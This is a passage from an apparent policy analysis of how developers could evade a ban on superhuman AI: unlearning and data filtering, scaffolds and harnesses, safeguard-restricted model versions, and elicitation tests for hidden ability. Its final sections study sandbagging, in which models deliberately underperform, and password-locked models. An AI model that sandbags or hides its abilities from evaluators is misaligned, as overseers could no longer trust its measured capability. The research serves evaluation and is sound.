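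The third model suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues first use ordinary unlearning to suppress an ability, then train a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one. The imitator acquires what the suppressed model does and leaves most of the hidden knowledge behind. Because training from random weights is expensive, they also tested a compromise that damages the old weights and then repairs them:

*new starting weights* = (1 − α) × *suppressed weights* + αβ × *random noise*

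The setting α controls how much of the old weights is removed, from none at zero to nearly all as it approaches one. Larger values made the removal more durable, but the repair took more computing power. At the strongest setting, the result was as hard to reverse as perfect filtering and took 60–80% of the computing power of retraining from scratch. A developer could come close to building another model with that much computing power, so this is an unattractive way to dodge a ban. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights. The treated model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained it on too little data.

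Developers can also prepare to remove an ability while they train the model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to steer what a model learns about a subject into a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined the method and tested it on biology, using a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, and set their weights to zero after training.

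The researchers then retrained the model until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did, which took 92 million tokens of biology. A model trained on data without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also needed 92 million, and one trained on data missing only biology needed 85 million. A model that had unlearned biology by a standard method, which scrambles its internal activations on the unwanted subject, needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so undoing the deletion took roughly two-thirds as much.

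Shilov and colleagues point out that a single training run produces two models, one with the biology knowledge and one without it. They see this as a benefit, because a trusted hospital or laboratory could have the full version. It would also let a company sell the version that falls outside a ban and keep the other for itself. To prevent this, a ban would have to cover possession as well as release.

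### Filtering a subject out of the training data

In the best-known filtering experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several much larger models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and tested this with questions about harmless facts that stand in for the dangerous ones. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pre-training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

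The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. On a version of the biology test that hid the answer options, they scored at chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about the missing subject for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The deficit largely remained, and it withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards that earlier researchers had added to finished models. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid the added safeguards.

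O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, because anyone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, code and skill to run thousands, and the extra computing costs little. They think the main obstacle is getting good data. The benchmark and data set they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text.

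That obstacle applies only to dangerous subjects. If a developer filtered out cooking, contract law or Portuguese to stay outside a ban, anyone could find plenty of text to train the ability back. The experiment therefore probably overstates how long such a weakness would last, at least against someone with enough data.

Results for biological models are mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models with three billion weights that predict laboratory measurements of proteins. A model trained on filtered data ranked viral proteins less accurately than an unfiltered one, scoring 0.116 lower on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. Fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other measurements narrowed the gap, but the filtered model still scored 0.063 lower than an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning. Training on the withheld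 data itself left no measurable gap. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that filtering the training data of Evo 2, an open-weight biology model, was not tamper-resistant in some circumstances.

### Wider gaps that cost less to close

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a much broader subject, medicine, by filtering it out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In some cases they removed only individual medical words and left the rest of the document in place. The largest model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

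The factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the model is in medicine, not how much training it would need to catch up if someone supplied the missing text. Marosi and Antal (2026) note in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that fine-tuning restored Rathi and Radford's models to the unfiltered baseline with less than 0.2% of the tokens used in pre-training, and that this share fell as the models grew.

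Marosi and Antal explain how the gap can widen even as closing it takes less training. They trained chess models with at least 9.7 million weights, but gave them no training signal on the moves players make when their king is in check. As training went on, these models fell further behind ordinary models at the same general level of play. When the researchers restored the missing signal, their best-trained models reached the target level with at most 0.78% of the tokens a new model would need, or up to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps.

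Most of the skill needed to respond to check can be learned from the rest of chess. Models trained only on games without any checks still gave the move actually played the top rank among the legal replies in 65–68% of test games, against 68–71% for ordinary models. Their main weakness was that they didn't stick to legal replies. To test whether any new rule would have been just as easy to learn, Marosi and Antal also taught the models an artificial rule with scrambled move labels. The two rules were equally hard for a new model to learn, but a model that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

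They found the same pattern elsewhere, including in a model of seven billion weights whose training text they had stripped of all but 3% of its Rust, a programming language. They also worked out how much an imperfect filter achieves. If a filter misses a share *f* of the relevant examples, then for models at the same stage of general progress:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(all examples) + (1 − *f*) × odds(no examples)

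Suppose a model trained on all the examples is right 99% of the time, so the odds of a correct response are 99 to 1. If a filter misses a tenth of the examples, the odds are still at least 9.9 to 1, and the model is right at least about 91% of the time. A developer who wants a deep weakness therefore has to filter very thoroughly. The formula worked without adjustment for replies to check and for questions about capital cities, but other skills needed adjustments fitted to the data.

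Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make a removed ability harder to train back as models grow. They filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during pre-training, used some of the discarded documents to push the model towards worse medical predictions. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, matching an unfiltered model took 130,000 tokens of medical papers after filtering alone and 390,000 after filtering with this suppression. In the largest, with about a billion weights, it took 100,000 and 2.09 million. Suppression therefore multiplied the tokens needed by about three in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, with little damage to other subjects.

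Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data, and far below the 85 million or more that Shilov and colleagues needed to restore a smaller model's ability in biology. The figures probably differ because the two teams set different targets. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker fine-tuned on medical papers and had to match an unfiltered model that had learned its medicine mainly from web pages. Shilov and colleagues had to match a model that had trained on the same kind of article they used in the test. A law that set an effort limit in tokens would mean little unless it also specified the level of performance the repaired model had to reach.

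### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A weakness that resists retraining can still be overcome by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary. Filtering had kept biological facts out of their weights but left intact their general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it.

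Most of this stopped when the models were also given a safeguard called circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same gap.

Supplying a passage takes almost no effort, so if it counts as a modification, ignorance of facts that anyone can look up is a removable weakness under even a very low effort limit. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a model with a search tool offers little extra help to a criminal who could run the same search. That is a good point about weapons, but under a ban on outperforming humans, a looked-up fact counts as much as the forgetful model's notes file. The next section covers the gains from search tools and other scaffolds in released systems.

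A passage may be much less useful to a model that lacks a whole field than to one that lacks a single fact. Rathi and Radford's filtered models produce medical words when the prompt contains them, but "almost always fail to use them correctly". One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The comparison is imperfect, because these models were smaller and nobody gave them a textbook page containing the answer.

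### Adding sight to a language model

An all-domains ban would probably treat vision as a domain, so a developer might consider selling a superb model that handles only text. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is the experiment that best shows what it takes to add vision to a language model. It combines two existing networks: Vicuna, a language model, and the image half of CLIP, which turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small adapter between them converts those numbers into a form Vicuna can process.

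They trained the combination in two stages on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. The first stage was a single pass through about 595,000 examples, and the second was three passes through 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The whole process took 18 hours, or 144 chip-hours, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026).

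*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that the improved LLaVA-1.5 took about a day to train on eight A100 chips. *V-GIFT* (2026) reports training a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a more recent language model of seven billion weights in about 12 hours on four newer H100 chips. Much of that saving probably comes from the faster chips.

These figures leave out the training of the vision network, because someone else had already trained and published it. If no suitable network existed, adding sight would take far more resources. The effort needed to remove this weakness therefore depends on what other people have released.

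LLaVA could hold a conversation about a picture, but models built this way can also describe things that aren't there. None of these papers shows such a model matching people at vision in general. A text model given mediocre vision with little training would therefore still fall outside a ban on AI that surpasses humans in all domains. A laboratory with an excellent vision network of its own could do much better than LLaVA's makers, perhaps with a similar amount of training.

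### The costs side by side

| How researchers made the weakness | What they spent to remove it | How much ability came back |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning facts, 8 billion weights (Deeb and Roger) | Up to six passes through 628 questions | At least 88% of accuracy on other forgotten facts |
| Unlearning visual knowledge (*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*) | Retraining on 20% of the forgotten data | Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 30.6% |
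| Unlearning biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 13 million tokens of biology | Matched an ordinary model's loss on biology |
| Confining biology to a few weights and deleting them, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 92 million tokens of biology | Matched an ordinary model's loss on biology |
| Filtering out weapons-related biology, 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens, 17 hours on two chips | Little; the deficit largely held |
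| The same filtered models (O'Brien and colleagues) | A relevant passage in the prompt, with no training | Answered well |
| Filtering out medicine, about 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | 100,000 tokens of medical papers | Matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers |
| Filtering and suppressing medicine, about 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | 2.09 million tokens of medical papers | Matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers |
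| Withholding replies to check in chess (Marosi and Antal) | At most 0.78% of the tokens a new model needs, before preparatory steps | Reached the target level |
| Building a model without image input, 7 billion weights (*V-GIFT*) | About 12 hours on four chips, plus an existing vision network | Could answer questions about images |

Most of these repairs would be too small for rules based on computing power to catch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, the longest relearning run by O'Brien and colleagues, on 305 million tokens, used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. MIRI's draft treaty leaves runs unrestricted below 10²² operations, roughly 800 times as many. Someone could train a model of about five trillion weights on the same tokens without having to report it.

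### Small models and narrow subjects

Shilov and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems, and even Llama 3 8B, with eight billion weights, is small compared with a model that might surpass humans. The trends with size also differ. Restoring filtered knowledge generally gets easier as models improve, while undoing Glarou and Jaggi's suppression gets harder. No one has followed either trend far enough to show what would happen with a model a thousand times larger.

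The subjects of these experiments are a bigger problem for anyone drafting a ban. Most of the experiments remove factual knowledge, often hazardous, and much of the testing uses multiple-choice questions or loss. General knowledge is only one of the ten domains listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and medicine would be at most part of it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can't be used for a skill such as coding, because it is hard to divide coding into pieces that reveal nothing about one another. Korean, Rust and replies to check in chess are closer to skills, but each is a small part of what a person can do.

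Some domains may be nearly impossible to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, a developer would struggle to filter out reasoning, which a model could pick up from almost any text. The easiest weaknesses to create deliberately would be in domains with separate data, such as images or sound, but because the data is separate, someone else could easily add it back.

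The forgetful model has a different kind of weakness. Its developers did not withhold text that would have taught it to remember last week, so there is none to train back in. LLaVA is the nearest comparison, since its makers added a component instead of restoring lost knowledge. But they had a finished vision network to add, while Hendrycks and colleagues could only suggest that a comparable module for long-term memory might one day exist.

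## What released systems show about tools, scaffolds and restricted versions

People usually use a language model through a product, in which other software controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which of its answers reach the customer. That software can make up for a weakness in the model without further training. It can also prevent customers from using an ability the model has.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

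The effect can be large, as it was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which Astra's score jumped. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it.

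ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, only the notes that the model wrote carried through the game. The Provider Adapter harness used two memory features that OpenAI had designed for its models. One kept the private reasoning that Astra does before each move. The other, compaction, summarised a long conversation so that the model could keep using it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces a similar gap in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness of the time. That harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early moves in long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose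 from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol in the official harness resembled the forgetful model on a small scale, although the test software caused the forgetting.

A domain test for a ban should use the higher score. The people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so a harness that erases the model's thoughts makes the comparison worse. OpenAI also uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the higher score is closer to what customers get. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817, than the 62.7% run, which cost $26,098 and used a higher reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

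ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that every company's model gets the same plain interface, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows both scores, labelled, which is sensible for ranking models. But a regulator enforcing a ban needs to find out whether anyone can get superhuman performance out of the model, and the score from the plain interface is the wrong measure of that.

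Help from tools should count only up to a point. When ARC Prize gave Astra a code interpreter, the model wrote search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter. A fair test would give people the same tools or take them away from the model.

Even 99.9% doesn't show that Astra outperforms all humans. At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline is a median. The Future of Life Institute's wording would require a comparison with the best players.

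The choice of harness would also become a legal question. In 2026 OpenAI wanted the harness that gave its models the higher score, but under a ban it would have a reason to want the plain interface, where they scored lower. It could defend that choice by pointing out that an independent foundation designed the plain interface to be neutral.

Careless readers can mistake a harness's contribution for a model's ability even when nobody is trying to get around a rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. The Next Web had published the same comparison itself.

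Someone other than a model's developer may be able to build a better harness for it. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building AI agents, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with their harness and 30.16% without it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements.

### A system made of several models

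In the earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that scored 72.9% on this benchmark, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. The best single models at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2% and 54.0%.

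Land's system works in three steps:

1. It makes up to 29 separate attempts at a puzzle. Some attempts reason in text, some work from an image of the grids and some write code. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the more expensive ones.
2. Three judges, which are also language models, each read the full reasoning behind every attempt and choose the two answers most likely to be right.
3. A judge's first choice earns two points and its second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the two guesses that the benchmark allows.

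Judging matters because often only a few attempts at a hard puzzle reach the right answer. On the public puzzles, the system solved seven more with judges than it would have with a majority vote, and the judges accounted for 13% of its total cost.

Land, an independent researcher, built the system over several months, using AI tools to help with both the code and the design. Nobody has peer-reviewed the paper, but ARC Prize itself scored the system on private puzzles. The 18.7-point gain is therefore fairly solid evidence that one person without a laboratory can greatly improve the performance of leading models.

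The method can't supply an answer that none of the models produces. Land shows one puzzle on which all 29 attempts failed, so judging them could not have helped. He also reports that rigid prompt templates and repeated revision made the results worse, so more scaffolding is not always better.

Imbue (2026), an AI company, reports similar success with different software. It used a language model to repeatedly change candidate programs and kept the ones that worked best. The company claims 2.8 times the score that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, gets by itself.

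By September 2026 a single model had outscored Land's system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a verified 90% on ARC-AGI-2 for Fable 5.1. A scaffold can thus show early what the next generation of models will do without one, so regulators have reason to watch scaffolds even if the law covers only models.

### How much extra training a cheap addition is worth

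An 18-point gain on one benchmark is hard to compare with a tripled score on another. Davidson and colleagues, who reviewed cheap improvements to finished models in 2023, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the addition. Their method has four steps:

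1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* and measure its performance, *p*.
2. Measure its performance again with the addition, *p*\*.
3. Estimate *C*′, the computing power that would train a model to reach *p*\* without the addition.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

In one example from Davidson and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned a second copy of a model to judge whether solutions to mathematical word problems were correct, had the original model write 100 solutions to each problem, and submitted the highest-rated one. With this help, a model with 6 billion weights did better than one with 175 billion that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model took about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above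 20.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training compute | Computing cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
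| A scaffold in which copies of the model plan, try and learn from mistakes | More than 10 on one coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained judge | More than 26 on one maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, and at 0.01% it would cost $5,000. These figures exclude labour, which can cost more. One method in the survey needed people to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

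The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results, which may come from the tests on which each method did best. They fitted a simple curve to the results of the scientific fine-tune combined with a vote among many answers, and got a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test. They say some of these figures seem implausibly high. They are more confident in the general finding that cheap additions can match a tenfold or hundredfold increase in pre-training.

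The unit also stops making sense when a bare model can't do the task at all. A notes file lets the forgetful model retell on Tuesday a story it first heard on Monday. No amount of extra pre-training would do that, so there is no *C*′ to divide by. Davidson and colleagues make this point about scaffolds that let a model run code, store memories or browse the web. So the measure fails for the kind of gap that a developer hoping to escape a ban would be most likely to leave.

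Another of their cautions is that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make an addition as useful as five times the training, because extra training usually helps with everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. For most purposes, that makes additions less impressive. But a model just outside an all-domains ban needs help in only one domain, which a narrow addition can provide.

The newer results from Land, Imbue and ARC Prize are scores, which nobody can safely convert into computing power. Imbue's factor of 2.8, for instance, means 2.8 times as many points, which might correspond to a small increase in training or a huge one. But the results show that large gains from outside software continued after the models of 2023. Davidson and colleagues expected this, since larger models often benefited more from additions than smaller ones.

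### Does a workaround remove a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues would say that much of this disguises a model's weaknesses. They object to "capability contortions", which include web search and the long records used in place of memory. A model often invents facts because it can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and GPT-5 scored zero out of four for avoiding such errors. Attaching a search engine reduces the errors, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues it conceals two separate weaknesses, the model's unreliable access to its own knowledge and its lack of a store of private experience that grows as it works.

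Their worry is practical as well as philosophical. A workaround can be brittle, and people who mistake it for real breadth will misjudge how close general intelligence is. They therefore test models with batteries of narrow tasks adapted from human psychology, where it is harder to use one ability to make up for the lack of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises their scoring because equal weights let a system earn points for speed even if it retains nothing. But he agrees with them about memory, and says that models use long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence".

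The argument is right about memory. Nothing in ARC Prize's results suggests that a harness that kept Astra's reasoning during play would also let it remember the game a month later. Someone who wanted an assistant to learn a job over a year would soon notice the difference between keeping reasoning during a task and remembering it afterwards.

It applies less well to the games themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues class puzzles of the ARC-AGI type under on-the-spot reasoning, a different domain from long-term memory. The Standard harness lowered Astra's reasoning score by making it hard to keep track of a game. The better harness removed an obstacle to an ability Astra already had, and calling that a disguise would be odd. Search engines are a harder case, because the facts come from outside the model.

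Aguilera Briones points out that the definition doesn't say whether performance that depends on prompting is enough, a gap that a court would notice too. If a model passes a test only when carefully prompted, two honest examiners could disagree about whether it has the ability.

A strict definition of general intelligence could also create a loophole in a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for workarounds because they want to stop people from announcing general intelligence too early. If a legislature copied that rule, a developer could offer the forgetful model with an excellent notes file and argue, citing them, that it has no long-term memory and is therefore legal, even though the product might do everything the legislature feared. For a ban, it makes more sense to count a workaround if it holds up on the tasks the domain is supposed to cover. For memory, that could mean a job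 lasting several weeks.

### Banning models or banning systems

All of this depends on what a ban applies to. If it covers models, and inspectors test the weights with nothing attached, Land's system is legal whatever it scores, because he changed no weights and each model he used would be tested separately. A company could then sell a model with one weak domain and let someone else supply the scaffold. Such a ban is easy to enforce, though, because few companies can afford to train a leading model, so inspectors would have few to visit.

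If the ban covers systems, Land's system would count at its full score. But every new scaffold would create another system to test, and anyone who can program and has access to a model can write one. It would also be unclear who had broken the law, since Land's system combines models from rival companies, neither of which designed the combination. And a legal model could become part of an illegal system as soon as a stranger published a better harness.

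A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by applying the ban to models but judging each model by the best system that someone could build around it within the effort limit. Developers would then have to consider scaffolds before releasing a model, and a hobbyist who wrote one afterwards would not be the main target. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a step toward this approach, since its definition concerns what an AI can enable "a device or software" to do.

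### Two versions of Claude

Scaffolds make a system more capable than the model inside it, but safeguards can make it less capable, and several companies now sell products restricted in this way.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. The two have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these blocks, beginning with the life sciences, and Anthropic planned to extend this to cybersecurity. The earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worked in a similar way, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June.

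Fable 5.1's safeguard for hacking has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic found that the safeguard triggered consistently in all its tests of hacking ability. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 in them, so Anthropic didn't report separate results for Fable 5.1.

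The weights can do much more. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working attack on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, succeeded in 131. The test left out some of the defences that protect a real browser, so the figures overstate the danger to ordinary users, but the difference between the models is large.

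Anthropic says it restricts the model because criminals could use it to help make biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. This is credible, given the test results and the drawbacks the company accepts to be cautious. Anthropic said in June that the safeguards on Fable 5 would sometimes block harmless requests, though they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For Fable 5.1 it loosened one rule to help defenders. The model may now look for flaws in source code, which a program's owner usually has, but not in compiled programs, where the person searching is more often an attacker.

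Fable 5.1 has the hacking ability, but a safeguard blocks it. A ban that covered only systems would treat Fable 5.1 as no better at hacking than Opus 4.8. That would be correct for the product, but inspectors would miss an ability that Anthropic can switch on for any customer it approves. For a ban to deal with both scaffolds and safeguards, inspectors need to test the model with its safeguards off and its best available scaffold on.

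Anthropic can remove the safeguard just by changing the configuration. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't fine-tune the safeguard away as they could with an open-weight model. They would have to trick the classifiers, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible. Anthropic was assessing its own defences, although it drew on outside testers.

Restrictions of this kind already make independent testing harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. On one programming benchmark, the rate of fallback to a weaker model was 100%. Professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering, because both appeared under the same name. An inspector who tested only the public product might therefore record the weaker model's score as the stronger model's limit.

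A gap in hacking probably would not take a model outside an all-domains ban. Hacking isn't among the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a model good at mathematics, reasoning and writing code would pass those domains anyway. The gap would matter under a law that listed narrower tasks, or under the Sanders–Casar bill, which reportedly bans the ability to hack past restrictions by itself.

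### Astra and Opus 4.7

The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI's tests without the safeguards showed that the ability is in the weights. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, also lists a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of how well models write attacks, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an obvious safety reason not to offer that ability to everyone, particularly a few weeks after its own agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

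Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is a different and less certain case. Anthropic had just decided to limit the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It said that Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were "not as advanced", and ITPro quotes it as saying that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". If those efforts worked, Anthropic deliberately gave a commercial model a real deficit in order to reduce misuse.

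The Decoder wrote that Anthropic "deliberately throttles cyber capabilities", but Anthropic said only that it had experimented with reducing them, and didn't say by how much. Opus 4.7 was also generally less capable than Mythos Preview, so it might have been worse at hacking even without training meant to reduce that skill. Anthropic also released it with safeguards that block requests suggesting dangerous uses, so a customer who finds Opus 4.7 unhelpful with an attack can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is being prevented from using it.

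Telling these possibilities apart would require a version without safeguards and an attempt to train the skill back. The experiments on smaller models suggest that the result would depend on how the skill was weakened. Knowledge that developers suppress in a finished model tends to return quickly, while a gap left by filtering the training data can last longer. Anthropic's phrase "during its training" could refer to either method.

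No ban existed for these companies to evade, and the reasons they gave concern misuse. But the cases show that a developer can sell the same weights as both a strong product and a weak one, and that at least one leading developer has tried to hold back a single skill during training. A company that wanted to stay outside a ban could use these existing methods.

A developer might escape the ban without doing anything to weaken its model. According to Anthropic, its Claude models, including Fable 5.1, produce only text. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme gives three of the ten points for vision to generating images and video, and three of the ten for hearing to speaking in a natural voice. On a strict reading, Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the world, therefore falls short in two domains because of an ordinary product decision. A customer could fill much of both gaps in an afternoon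 by connecting it to an image generator and a speech program.

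## How evaluators test for ability that a model does not show

A model may have abilities in its weights that don't show up in any test. If a ban counted reachable capability, meaning what a model could do after modest work, evaluators would need to find these abilities. Since 2024 researchers have practised by building models with a known hidden ability and then trying to bring it out.

### Why a model might score badly

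A model may fail a biology exam because it knows little biology, because a safeguard blocked its answers, or because the evaluators prompted it badly. For example, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. The model may also be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can train a model to sandbag, but *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have also done it in controlled experiments without being told to.

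Evaluators can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If a better prompt raises the score, the old prompt had lowered it, and if turning off the safeguard raises the score, the safeguard was hiding the ability. For example, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored zero on a written test about biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a copy that no longer refused and was better at searching the web. The copy beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

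Sandbagging is hard to tell apart from inability, because a model that imitates a weaker one well makes the same mistakes. The usual test is to fine-tune the model on a few correct answers. A handful of worked solutions can't teach algebra, so if the model gets much better at algebra after training on them, it must have known most of it already. If the improvement takes thousands of examples, the model is probably learning. Results in between are hard to interpret.

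Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. This definition is narrower than reachable capability because it leaves out abilities that a user could easily add by fine-tuning. The forgetful model doesn't possess long-term memory in this sense, because no reasonable prompt makes it remember yesterday, though a notes file might still make memory reachable.

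### Models that do well only with a password

To test evaluators' methods, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models whose real ability they already knew. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password and measured how close they came.

Most of the locked models had about seven billion weights. On programming and mathematics problems, which need long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a full solution. On a fourth task, explaining what was wrong with code, the model fine-tuned on reference answers never performed as well as it did with the password.

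When researchers had locked a model's ability in several subjects, fine-tuning it on 512 demonstrations from one of them usually restored the others as well, even if each subject had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little to restore the locked ones.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them far below their full ability, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

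The abilities that matter most under a ban on AI that surpasses humans are those no person has, so nobody can write good demonstrations of them to train the model on. Evaluators can sometimes still recognise a correct answer, such as a program that runs or a proof that passes checking, and reward the model for producing one. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on their locked models and recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes in code. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one-billion-weight model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

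Greenblatt and colleagues caution against generalising too far from their results. A real model might hide an ability in a more complicated way than behind a password. They also added most of their locks to finished models by fine-tuning. When they instead trained small models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data, although the total was still small. They did not try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, as a determined developer might.

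### Later attempts disagree about fine-tuning

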